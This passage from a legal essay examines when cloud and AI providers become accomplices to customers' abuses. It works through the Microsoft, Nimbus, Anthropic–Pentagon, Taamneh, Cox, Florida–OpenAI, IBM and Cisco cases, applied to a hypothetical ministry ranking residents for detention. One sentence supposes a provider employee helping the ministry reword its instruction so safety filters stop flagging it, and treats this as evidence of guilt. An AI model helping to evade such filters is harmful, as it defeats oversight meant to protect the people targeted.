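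Pressure and money probably mattered too. Employees were protesting, and 60 investors had asked Microsoft in July to review how it monitors customers. But internal documents from 2023 included an estimate that the partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, according to +972 Magazine. A company expecting that much revenue has little reason to look for a breach until a front-page story reports one.

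The known cases are also a biased sample. Providers rarely announce that they have refused a contract or closed an account, so outsiders mostly know about the cases that journalists uncovered. The Microsoft case shows that internal checks can fail badly, but we can't infer from it how often they fail.

### Project Nimbus

A provider may also have signed a contract that gives up its right to enforce its policies. Since 2021, Google and Amazon have supplied cloud services to the Israeli government, including its military, under Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion. Microsoft bid for the contract and lost.

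In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on leaked Israeli government documents that describe the terms of the Nimbus contract. According to their reporting, the contract bars Google and Amazon from suspending or restricting the government's access, even if its use of the services breaks the companies' policies. A company that did so would face financial penalties and legal action. If this is accurate, neither company could lawfully have done under Nimbus what Microsoft did a month earlier.

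Google has said that Israeli ministries using Nimbus must follow its terms of service and acceptable-use policy, and that the contract is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work. This doesn't necessarily contradict the leak, because the policy could still bind the ministries even if Google has given up its main means of enforcing it.

The reported plan to move Unit 8200's data to Amazon illustrates this, though it is unclear whether Nimbus would have covered the data. A customer that expects a provider to enforce its policy against it can choose the supplier whose contract protects it most, and a large government can ask for that protection in its tender. A provider's best chance to enforce its policy may therefore come before it signs the contract.

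### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

When the Defense Department demanded access to Claude for "all lawful uses" in autumn 2025, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

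On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the department would declare it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

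In the case documents, no one accuses the department of breaking the two bans. The parties disagreed over what the contract should prohibit, not over how Anthropic had enforced it. The department complained that a supplier was trying to get a veto over military operations. An official wrote that Anthropic had asked for an "approval role", and later explained that Anthropic had said the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the bans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought operational control beyond the usage policy.

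Even so, critics of Anthropic have a reasonable argument that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Anthropic had no technical means of stopping an operation, but a commander might still hesitate if a lawyer thought the contract forbade it. The department was free to buy from someone else, as the California court also said, but it did not follow that it could punish the company.

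The courts have since divided. The California ruling of 27 August, in Anthropic's favour, concerned a designation under one procurement statute and the wider bans. The department had also excluded Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to that decision go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the court upheld the exclusion on 25 September. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, two of the three judges held that Hegseth had acted within the statute and the Constitution, and that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility.

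On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 law stands unless the court agrees.

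Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Microsoft, by contrast, disabled some of a military customer's services and kept most of the business. A provider considering a restriction on its own government now has to consider that it might also lose other customers.

### What a policy gives the victims

Acceptable-use policies seldom give anyone the right to make a provider enforce them. They are usually worded so that the provider "may" suspend a customer. A provider that chooses not to has broken no promise to that customer, and it has generally made none to the people the customer harms.

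Someone who is not a party to a contract can sometimes enforce it if the parties made it for that person's benefit. A detainee might argue that a ban on abusive policing exists to protect people like them. But Amazon's and Google Cloud's standard agreements state that they create no such rights for third parties, which would defeat the argument in most cases. Accomplice law, not the policy, determines whether a provider is liable for continuing to serve a customer it knows to be a wrongdoer, the issue in the US Supreme Court case Cox v. Sony.

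Enforcement records may be more useful to a victim than the policy itself. A complaint, an internal review or an engineer's email to a manager can show what the provider knew and when. If an engineer in version C emailed a manager about the detentions in the fourth month and the provider carried on, a detainee's lawyer could use that email as evidence that the provider knew. This risk gives the provider's lawyers a reason to prefer that no one at the company asks what customers are doing.

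## When a seller becomes an accomplice

In US law, a provider that knows a customer is doing wrong is not automatically an accomplice. If an engineer's email proved that the provider knew, a detainee's lawyer would still have to show that it took part in the detentions. In cases about sugar, morphine, guns and social media, judges have had to distinguish selling to a wrongdoer from taking part in the wrongdoing. They often ask whether the seller treated the wrongdoer like any other customer.

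### Elements and states of mind

The usual starting point is Halberstam v. Welch, a 1983 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The US Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) restates its three elements of aiding and abetting:

1. Someone else commits a wrongful act that causes an injury.
2. The helper is generally aware, at the time of helping, of playing a role in something illegal or wrongful.
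3. The helper knowingly and substantially assists the wrong.

The third element requires the help to contribute to the wrongful act, so helping the wrongdoer in general is not enough. A caterer who feeds the ministry's officers helps the ministry, but does little to help it detain people.

The parties often argue most about the mental element. Knowledge means being aware of the relevant facts, such as that officers are detaining people straight from the list. Purpose means wanting the wrong to succeed. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a lawyers' guide to criminal liability for generative AI, prosecutors can also establish a guilty state of mind through wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding facts that would make one's conduct unlawful.

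A provider therefore takes a risk if it tells its staff never to ask what a suspicious customer is doing. But wilful blindness has to be deliberate, and a company that never looked closely at one account among a million has probably been inattentive. Wilful blindness is also a better substitute for knowledge than for purpose, since someone who avoids finding out about a crime does not necessarily want it to happen.

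Criminal cases generally require purpose. In a 1938 case, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a criminal accomplice must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". Civil courts have traditionally required less. Judge Pillard (2026) explained in *Atchley v. AstraZeneca UK Limited* that a seller may be liable to the victims of a crime that was merely a natural consequence of the sale.

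The Supreme Court has since used Hand's formula in two civil cases, so defendants now argue that victims must prove purpose too. Pillard rejected that reading of the federal anti-terrorism statute, which requires only that the defendant help "knowingly". The disagreement matters for the ministry's provider because it is working for the fee and does not want anyone detained.

### Sugar and morphine

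In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the US Supreme Court considered the case of distributors of sugar, yeast and cans, some of which ended up with illegal distillers. The appeals court thought a jury could find that some of the distributors had knowingly supplied the distillers, but it reversed their convictions for conspiracy, which requires joining an agreement to commit a crime. The Supreme Court upheld the reversal, holding that a person who sells materials knowing they will be used to make illegal spirits does not join the distillers' conspiracy if he does not know of it.

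Three years later the Court upheld a seller's conviction. Direct Sales, a mail-order drug company, supplied morphine to a small-town doctor named John Tate, who distributed it illegally. Justice Elena Kagan later summarised the evidence in an opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025). An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, while Tate bought 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much by weight. Direct Sales gave him special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even though the Bureau of Narcotics had warned the company that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

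Justice Wiley Rutledge concluded that the company knew what Tate was doing and intended to cooperate with him. The product also mattered, because anyone could buy sugar but the law restricted morphine, which made a huge morphine order much harder to explain innocently. According to LexPlug's *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, a student summary of the case, Rutledge also relied on the seller's "stake in the venture".

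A general AI model is closer to sugar than to morphine, since the ministry can lawfully buy one and most buyers have innocent uses for it. This makes it harder to infer guilt from the sale alone, but a provider can still behave like Direct Sales. For example, it might learn of the detentions and then offer the ministry a discount for scoring another 40,000 residents. Volume discounts are ordinary in cloud computing, but offering one after such a warning could be evidence of guilt.

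Just Security compares two more recent prosecutions. Employees of Backpage, a website known for prostitution ads, removed explicit offers from the ads and coached advertisers on wording. Two of its officers pleaded guilty, and prosecutors won convictions against three others. FedEx, by contrast, allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings from the authorities. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial without giving a reason, although UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations.

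Just Security suggests that the results differed because of how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and how far the company had shaped its service around the crime. FedEx carried the pharmacies' parcels as it did everyone else's. Detailed help is normal in fine-tuning and embedded engineering, so a provider of those services would have to rely more on the other two factors. Most of what an embedded engineer does for a dishonest bank would be equally useful to an honest one, while Backpage's coaching was useful only to people selling something illegal.

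### Service on equal terms

In Halberstam, the helper was Linda Hamilton, the partner and bookkeeper of Bernard Welch, a burglar who killed a man during a break-in. She did not know that a burglary would take place that night, let alone a killing. But she had helped turn stolen goods into wealth that looked legitimate, and the court found that she was generally aware she was helping with some kind of nighttime property crime. Violence was a foreseeable risk of such crime, so she was liable for the death.

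The court weighed six factors to decide whether Hamilton's help was substantial: the nature of the act, the amount of help, whether the helper was present, the relationship with the wrongdoer, the helper's state of mind and how long the help lasted. These factors clearly cover a provider's knowledge and the length of its work. They do not include the power to stop the wrong, so control counts for less in accomplice law than one might expect.

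Taamneh applied these factors to technology companies. A gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, alleging that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money and did too little to remove the group. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It accepted that ISIS had committed a wrong and that the companies knew they played some role in its activities, but held that they had not knowingly and substantially assisted the attack.

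The family had not alleged that ISIS planned the shooting on the platforms, or that the companies gave ISIS any special treatment. The recommendation algorithms matched users to ISIS videos the same way they matched them to anything else. The companies' relationship with ISIS was "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent", like their relationship with most users. The family also identified no duty for a company to cut off customers after it discovers they are using its service for something illegal.

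Human review of some material did not change the result. The family alleged that Google had approved ISIS videos for a share of advertising revenue, but did not say in their complaint how much money was involved, how many accounts Google had approved or what the videos contained.

Under Taamneh, the weaker the evidence that a defendant knew about the wrong, the stronger the evidence of assistance must be, and vice versa. A looser connection between the help and the injury also requires stronger proof of guilt. A provider of a generic service is therefore harder to hold liable, because it gives the wrongdoer no special help and usually knows little about the wrong.

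Mentzer (2025) argues in *Reading Minds* that the Court ultimately decided the case on the principle that people are not usually liable for failing to act. A provider that simply leaves an account open can rely on that principle, but one whose engineers are still writing code for the customer cannot.

### Smith & Wesson and known bad customers

In 2025 the Supreme Court made it harder to hold a company liable for supplying customers it knows to be dishonest. Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they aided dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers. A federal statute bars most lawsuits over the misuse of guns but allows them against companies that knowingly violate certain laws. Mexico argued that the manufacturers had done so as accomplices.

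In her unanimous opinion, as The Volokh Conspiracy excerpts it, Kagan accepted that some dealers break the law and that the manufacturers know it. But the manufacturers sold "to everyone, and on equivalent terms". Ordinary merchants become liable only if they take steps to promote the crime and make it their own. She even doubted that selling to known rogue dealers could, on its own, ever be aiding and abetting.

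Mexico also had not named the dealers or explained how the manufacturers would have identified them. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who supplied the dealers. An AI developer whose model reaches the ministry through a cloud company could make a similar argument, especially if the cloud company keeps all the prompts to itself.

It also wasn't enough for Mexico to show that traffickers liked certain designs, such as guns with Spanish names, because law-abiding customers might like them too. Similarly, an AI model that is very good at sorting police files will appeal to repressive governments, but that appeal alone doesn't make its developer their accomplice.

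### A government ministry as the customer

Atchley is the reported case that most resembles the running example. American victims of attacks in Iraq and their families sued pharmaceutical and medical equipment companies that had sold to Iraq's Ministry of Health, which was controlled by a militia called Jaysh al-Mahdi. According to the complaint, the companies paid bribes worth at least 20% of each contract and supplied extra goods for free. The militia allegedly funded its attacks with the bribes and by reselling the goods.

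On 23 January 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington allowed the case to proceed after reconsidering it in light of Taamneh. Pillard called the companies' dealings with the militia "bespoke", and Taamneh had involved nothing comparable. The victims did not have to trace a particular bribe to a particular attack, because their complaint tied the companies' help to attacks in a limited area over a limited period.

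The court's reasons for inferring knowledge would worry a provider with engineers on site. The suppliers' local agents signed contracts inside the ministry's headquarters, where they allegedly walked past armed fighters and militia posters. Newspapers and the US State Department had reported that the militia controlled the ministry, and the companies had security departments whose work included reading such reports. These are allegations from the complaint, which the court had to assume were true at that stage, and the victims would still have to prove them at trial.

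But the Atchley ruling does not mean that customization alone creates liability. Pillard thought that perhaps the strongest sign of guilt was the unusual kind of help given, which included bribes and free goods off the books. An AI provider that sends engineers to a ministry under a normal contract has done nothing comparable. It could also argue that custom work is now a routine product that it also sells to banks and hospitals. The detainees could answer that a routine business can still have a close relationship with each customer, and that the engineers were not at arm's length from the ministry.

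Other courts have dismissed claims where the connection was less direct. The Second Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in New York, rejected a claim against a bank that had served two fertilizer companies. Smugglers took the companies' product into Afghanistan, where bombs made with it killed or injured the people in the case. The ministry's ranking is more directly connected to the harm than the bank's services or the drug companies' bribes were, because officers take names straight from it.

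### Cox and the meaning of "tailored"

The most recent Supreme Court decision on the subject involved Cox Communications, an internet service provider. Cox received more than 160,000 notices linking its subscribers to copyright violations, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). It issued warnings and suspended some customers, but music companies said it kept serving known infringers. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion.

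On 25 March 2026 the Court reversed the finding of liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that contributory infringement, the copyright version of helping another's wrong, now requires intent. A copyright owner can show intent only by proving that the company induced the infringement or provided a service "tailored to that infringement". Cox had done neither, even if it knew what particular subscribers were doing.

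The two routes come from earlier cases. In 1984 the Court found Sony not liable for selling its video recorder, because people could use it lawfully to record a television programme and watch it later. In 2005 the Court held the file-sharing company Grokster liable because the company had encouraged piracy, for instance by marketing its software to users of Napster, a similar service known for copied music.

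The Court considers a service tailored to infringement if it is "not capable of substantial or commercially significant noninfringing uses", as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Customizing a service for one client does not by itself make it "tailored" in this sense. If engineers spend a year customizing every detail of a document search system for a single publisher, the system is still not tailored to infringement, because the publisher can use it to search documents lawfully. A program that could only make illegal copies of films would be tailored to infringement even if a million people bought the same version.

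Custom work can still lead to liability through inducement. An embedded engineer who urged the publisher to copy a competitor's books, and showed its staff how, would be encouraging infringement even though the tool itself is lawful.

All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, disagreed with the majority's reasoning. She argued that the earlier cases had left room for other forms of secondary liability, including aiding and abetting, and that the majority closed it off "without any meaningful explanation". She also thought the ruling undermined a 1998 law that protects internet companies from liability if they meet certain conditions, including having a policy for cutting off repeat infringers. A company that faces no realistic risk of liability has little reason to meet those conditions. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme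 Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, says the majority seemingly abandoned a test that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years, under which a company could be liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it.

The ruling does not cover every copyright claim against a provider. Under the separate doctrine of vicarious liability, a company can be liable if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to supervise. The appeals court had rejected a vicarious liability claim against Cox because the company charged a flat monthly fee whatever its customers did. AI providers often charge by the amount of text processed, so they might find that defence harder to use.

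Cox is not binding in the same way outside copyright. The Copyright Act does not say when someone is liable for another person's infringement, and Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that Congress ordinarily creates secondary liability expressly. Congress did so in the anti-terrorism statute that governed Taamneh and Atchley. State courts have their own rules on helping someone else commit a wrong. Neither state courts applying those rules nor judges applying the terrorism law have to ask whether a service was "tailored" in the copyright sense.

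Although Cox is a copyright case, defendants in other fields will cite it, and some judges will find it persuasive. Seven justices joined an opinion that let a company keep serving customers it had reason to think were breaking the law. Within copyright, the Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make it harder to sue AI companies over what their users generate.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

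Unlike internet access, a standard chatbot composes an answer to whatever the user asks. Florida is investigating whether that can make the provider an accomplice to murder.

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. A year later Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors reviewed the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder." The investigation relies on Florida law, described in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), under which anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a person in committing a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it.

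OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available from public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity" (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). She also said the company had proactively shared information with the police.

Both parts of the reply address the elements of aiding and abetting. If the information was easy to find elsewhere, the help was arguably less substantial. But the sugar in Falcone was also easy to find, and the Court did not acquit the sellers for that reason alone. If ChatGPT did not encourage the shooting, that counts against a finding of purpose. Florida's announcement did not describe ChatGPT's answers, so outsiders could not tell from it how specific the answers were or whether the questions had made the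 plan obvious.

Even if ChatGPT gave a very specific answer, it is not a person in law, so prosecutors would have to connect the crime to the state of mind of people at OpenAI. Quite possibly no employee saw the conversation before the shooting. The subpoena suggests that prosecutors are looking for such a connection. It asks for policies and training materials on users who threaten violence and on reporting possible crimes to the police, as well as organisational charts and a list of ChatGPT employees. These records might show that managers knew of a danger and chose to accept it. But knowing of a general danger is very different from knowing of a particular shooting, and courts rarely treat a failure to report someone as aiding them.

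The attorney general also filed a civil suit against OpenAI on 1 June. In September, he said he would push for new laws imposing criminal penalties on companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). That may mean he considers existing law inadequate, though he was also running for election in November.

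Later that month, he asked a judge to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had additional safety measures, according to Kveglis's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (2026). Rohrer's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026), published on 29 September, still described criminal charges as possible.

The Florida case is a reason to doubt that a generic product is always the safest to sell. OpenAI offers ChatGPT to everyone, as the defendants in Taamneh did with their platforms. But those platforms mostly passed on what other people had written, while a chatbot can give help specific to one user's plan without any employee deciding to give it. A prosecutor could therefore have strong evidence that the company assisted a crime and almost none that it knew about it. It is unclear how far courts will let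 strong evidence of assistance make up for weak evidence of knowledge when the help came from a machine.

### Applying the test to the ministry

A detainee would first need a law that lets victims sue those who help a wrongdoer. US courts do not presume that a federal statute letting victims sue a wrongdoer also lets them sue accomplices. The anti-terrorism statute does allow suits against accomplices, but it protects American nationals and applies only to acts that a designated foreign terrorist organisation committed, planned or authorised, so it would not cover the acts of an ordinary interior ministry. The detainee might instead use a US state's general law on civil wrongs, or international law, as in the lawsuit against Cisco over technology for the Chinese authorities.

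The detention must also be wrongful under whichever law the court applies, and the ministry may well have made it legal in its own country. If the detainee gets past these obstacles, the arguments would differ across the three versions.

| | The detainee's best argument | The provider's best argument |
|---|---|---|
| A: API access | The model applied the rule about demonstrations to each person's file | No employee knew, and the ministry got the same service as everyone else |
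| B: Supported fine-tuning | Specialists who knew the purpose trained a model to repeat the ministry's judgments | Questioning suspects is lawful, and the help ended before the detentions |
| C: Embedded engineers | Engineers wrote the rule and kept working after they learned of the detentions | The provider wanted a fee, and the system can also find real criminals |

The claim in version A is weak because, as in Florida, the model's answers are specific but the company has only a generic relationship with the customer. Even if a reviewer later found the ranking and the provider left the account open, Taamneh and Smith & Wesson would make liability unlikely. The claim would be much stronger if an employee then helped the ministry reword its instruction so that the safety filters stopped flagging it, because that would resemble Backpage's coaching.

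In version B the specialists actively helped with the ranking itself, so the dispute would probably be about what they knew while they were helping, which is the legal test. They knew that the ministry wanted to question people, which the police can do lawfully. But human rights groups had already reported detentions without charge, and the sample files might have shown that demonstrators got the worst verdicts. If a specialist noticed this and a manager told the team not to look into it, the detainee could argue wilful blindness. Without such evidence, the case could go either way.

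Version C gives the detainee the strongest civil claim, at least for detentions after the engineers learn what officers do with the list and keep the system running anyway. The engineers have a close relationship with the ministry, even if they are never present at an arrest. A court that required only knowledge could well find the provider liable.

If the court required purpose, or if a prosecutor brought the case, the result would be much less certain. The engineers want the system to work, but they may regret the detentions. A prosecutor would probably rely on Direct Sales to argue that someone who keeps helping, for a profit and with full knowledge, has joined in the crime. The defence would reply that the drug company in that case pushed Tate to buy more morphine, while the engineers never encouraged the ministry to detain more people.

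Detainees whom the ministry held by mistake face a further difficulty, since the provider may not have known about the errors. Halberstam could help them, because under it a provider liable as an accomplice to the detention of government critics may also be liable for other wrongs that were a foreseeable risk of helping. Mistaken detentions are a very foreseeable risk of a list like this. If the provider is not an accomplice to the policy, these detainees would probably have to argue that the system itself was defective or that someone built it carelessly.

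## Technology built for a government that commits abuses

The ministry's detainees could also rely on international law, which has its own rules on accomplices. Courts developed those rules in criminal trials, beginning with those of bankers and suppliers who had done business with the Nazi regime. American judges later applied them in civil suits against IBM and Cisco. Both suits directly raised the question of customization, because the plaintiffs alleged that the company had adapted its technology to help a government persecute people.

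### A banker, a gas supplier and a chemical company

In the Ministries Case, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the banker Karl Rasche of aiding crimes against humanity. Rasche had arranged large loans to a fund that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, controlled personally, and the tribunal found that he knew what the money was for. It compared making a loan to selling building materials for a house that the seller knows will be used for an unlawful purpose. The tribunal said such a sale might be immoral, but would not call it a crime. Judge Shira Scheindlin of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York discussed the acquittal in *In re South African Apartheid Litigation* (2009).

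Bruno Tesch owned a firm that sold Zyklon B, a poison gas for killing lice and other pests, which the SS used to murder people in concentration camps. A British military court convicted him and his second-in-command. The court heard evidence that Tesch had agreed to train SS men to kill people with the gas. But the judge advocate, the court's neutral legal adviser, said that supplying the gas was enough to convict the accused if they knew it would be used to kill people.

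Employees of the chemical company I.G. Farben had also sold the gas to the SS, believing it was for delousing. An American tribunal acquitted them on this charge because the evidence did not show that they knew about the killings. They and Tesch had supplied the same product to the same customer, so the different verdicts depended on whether the sellers knew how it was being used. Rasche's case was different because he had the knowledge but supplied only money.

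The court acquitted Joachim Drosihn, Tesch's chief gassing technician, who stood trial with him. The judge advocate had advised that Drosihn's knowledge could not make him guilty unless he was in a position to influence or prevent the supply of gas. The court gave no reasons for its verdicts, so this advice is the best guide to why it acquitted him.

The advice is reassuring for only some embedded engineers. A junior engineer who knows about the detentions but has no say over the project is in a position similar to Drosihn's. An engineer who can delete a rule or switch off the list is in a different position, as is the manager who decides whether the engineers stay.

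### IBM and apartheid

The Alien Tort Statute, a US law of 1789, lets federal courts hear claims by foreigners over wrongs that violate international law. It had little effect until 1980, when an appeals court in New York allowed a foreign torture case to go ahead. After that, victims often used it to sue over abuses abroad.

In 2002, South Africans who had suffered under apartheid sued IBM, several carmakers and several banks. In 2009, Judge Scheindlin decided which claims could continue, and at that stage she had to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true. She held that merely doing business with a government that violates international law does not make a company liable. To decide what does, she compared Rasche, a banker who made loans to the SS, with Tesch, who sold it poison gas. She reasoned that money and building materials are interchangeable, but the gas was the means by which the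 SS committed the crime. A company that provides the means has helped enough to be an accomplice, even if the criminal could have obtained them elsewhere.

The distinction doesn't fit Tesch's case perfectly, because Scheindlin's clearest examples were goods specifically designed to kill or injure, and Zyklon B was a pesticide with ordinary customers. She dealt with this by treating a product's lawful uses as relevant to what the seller knew, not to how much the sale had helped the crime. So a supplier can provide the means of a crime without customizing anything.

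Customization mattered a great deal in IBM's case, however. The company had allegedly sold the South African government computers to register and segregate people and to strip black South Africans of their citizenship. Its employees had also allegedly helped develop the software that produced the identity documents. Scheindlin thought such customized systems were indispensable for segregating a nation of millions.

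The customization also helped the plaintiffs show knowledge. Scheindlin found their direct allegations of it "somewhat thin", but thought a company that did the programming had plausibly understood the project. IBM had allegedly conceded that its products might be used for repression and added that it was not its policy to tell customers how to behave, which Scheindlin called wilful blindness.

She did not let every claim about computers continue, as the following examples from her ruling show.

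| Alleged help to the apartheid government | Could the claim continue? |
|---|---|
| IBM's customized population registry and identity systems | Yes, for aiding apartheid |
| IBM computers sold to the prisons department | No, although many people knew that the prisons held and tortured political prisoners |
| IBM computers rented to arms manufacturers | No, this was only doing business with a bad actor |
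| Military vehicles used against civilians | Yes, for aiding killings and apartheid |
| Ordinary cars and trucks sold to the police | No |
| Bank loans | No |

IBM eventually won. Later in 2009 the Second Circuit ruled in another case that an accomplice under the statute must act with the purpose of helping the crime. The same judge dismissed the remaining claims against IBM and Ford in *In re South African Apartheid Litigation* (Scheindlin, 2014), and the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Balintulo v. Ford Motor Co* (2015).

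The appeals court accepted that designing technology in the United States to help South Africa separate the races could connect a case closely enough to the United States for a lawsuit there. But it found that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that IBM acted with the required purpose. It also held that bidding unsuccessfully for such a contract does not violate international law, according to Justia's *Balintulo v. Ford Motor Co., No. 14-4104 (2d Cir. 2015)*. A lawyer for the plaintiffs called it "astounding" that the judges did not consider IBM's conduct purposeful, according to Insurance Journal's *Court Upholds Dismissal of Apartheid Claims Against Ford, IBM* (2015).

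### The allegations against Cisco

Cisco, a Californian company, makes networking equipment and software. In 2011, practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, sued Cisco and two of its executives. The plaintiffs, thirteen Chinese nationals and an American, alleged that Cisco had helped Chinese officials find Falun Gong practitioners and that the officials had then detained and tortured them. *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (Berzon and Christen, 2023), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, details their allegations.

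According to the plaintiffs, Chinese officials wanted a national internet surveillance system, the Golden Shield, but China did not yet have the technology. Cisco allegedly won the design work in 2001 and built a library of "signatures", patterns of online activity typical of Falun Gong practitioners, so that the software could recognise individuals. It also allegedly connected the system to databases of practitioners' addresses, finances, relatives and contacts. Police throughout China could open the resulting profiles, which grew after each interrogation, and interrogators allegedly used them to force people to renounce their beliefs.

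Cisco's alleged involvement continued after delivery. The plaintiffs said engineers in San Jose tested and maintained the system and regularly added Falun Gong signatures to its security upgrades. Cisco also allegedly trained the police and agents of Office 610, the Communist Party body created to persecute the movement.

Cisco denies the allegations, including that it built software to recognise members of a persecuted group. It has said that it sells the same equipment in China as elsewhere and does not customize its products for repression. If that is true, it is more like the companies that sold ordinary trucks to the South African police. Whether Cisco customized its products is the most important fact here, but the case ended before a trial and no court has decided it.

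### Why lawful uses did not protect Cisco

A trial judge dismissed the suit in 2014, but the Ninth Circuit revived most of it in 2023. Judge Marsha Berzon, who wrote the main opinion, held that an accomplice's help must have a substantial effect on the crime. Cisco argued that the help also had to be "specifically directed" at the crime. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had adopted that requirement in 2013 but rejected it a year later, and Berzon followed the later ruling.

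She found the alleged effect substantial for three reasons. Each of the thirteen Chinese plaintiffs said the authorities could not have detected them without the Golden Shield. A former Office 610 agent had described the technology as essential for managing information about three of them. Cisco's help was also more valuable because China could not yet make anything equivalent.

Cisco replied that the police could use its products lawfully. Berzon agreed that they had done so for some legitimate work, but she did not think this made Cisco's help less substantial. She relied partly on the case of Charles Taylor, a former president of Liberia. In 2013 a war crimes court upheld his conviction for helping rebels who committed atrocities in neighbouring Sierra Leone. Taylor had given them weapons, but also satellite phones, a long-range radio and a guesthouse, where they discussed peace and also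 collected arms and money. The court said that "perfectly innocuous items, such as satellite phones" could assist crimes, depending on the effect they actually had.

Berzon's approach makes it easier than Scheindlin's to treat a standard product as criminal assistance, because a judge looks at how the product helped the criminals rather than what kind of product it is. US domestic accomplice law gives considerable protection to a seller who treats all customers alike, but under Berzon's approach most of that protection has to come from the mental element. Otherwise, a phone company could become an accomplice to whatever the police did with its phones.

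### Knowledge or purpose

Berzon decided that knowledge was enough, as most international tribunals have since Nuremberg. A helper has the necessary knowledge if they are aware of a substantial likelihood that their help will assist a crime, and judges can infer this awareness from widespread reports of abuse.

The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco's internal files described the system's goal as *douzheng*, which they translate as "violent struggle" and say is the Party's term for campaigns of persecution and torture. They also alleged that shareholders had raised concerns about abuses in seven resolutions between 2002 and 2010, and that the US State Department had reported on the detention and torture of practitioners every year since 1999.

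The Second and Fourth Circuits require purpose, relying largely on the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The Second Circuit also took Rasche's acquittal in an older case as evidence that a helper must want the crime. Berzon and Scheindlin disagreed, both concluding that Rasche went free because lending money was not the kind of act that counts as aiding a crime. An AI provider that wants only its fee would benefit from the Second Circuit's reading. If Berzon and Scheindlin are right, Rasche's case offers little protection to a company that builds the system a government uses to find its victims.

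Berzon added in a footnote that the allegations would probably satisfy a purpose test too, because Cisco had allegedly tailored its software, training and messaging to the authorities' illegal goals and would not have won the contracts otherwise. But almost any supplier builds what the customer wants in order to get paid. If that proves purpose, the purpose test barely differs from a knowledge test, at least for custom work. The IBM case suggests that the Second Circuit would require more. Cisco's alleged marketing is probably stronger evidence, since the plaintiffs say its brochures at Beijing trade shows presented its services as useful for the *douzheng* of Falun Gong.

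Judge Morgan Christen agreed that accomplices can be liable under international law, but would have dismissed the claims under the Alien Tort Statute. She reasoned that to find Cisco liable, a court would have to find that the Chinese Communist Party and China's security ministry had violated international law, which could damage relations between the United States and China.

### The Supreme Court's reversal

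On 23 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ended the claims in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) for a reason that had little to do with Cisco's conduct. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for six justices that the Alien Tort Statute allows courts to hear certain cases but does not itself give anyone a right to sue. She also held that judges cannot create such rights, although the Court had said in 2004 that they could, with great caution, for well-established rules of international law.

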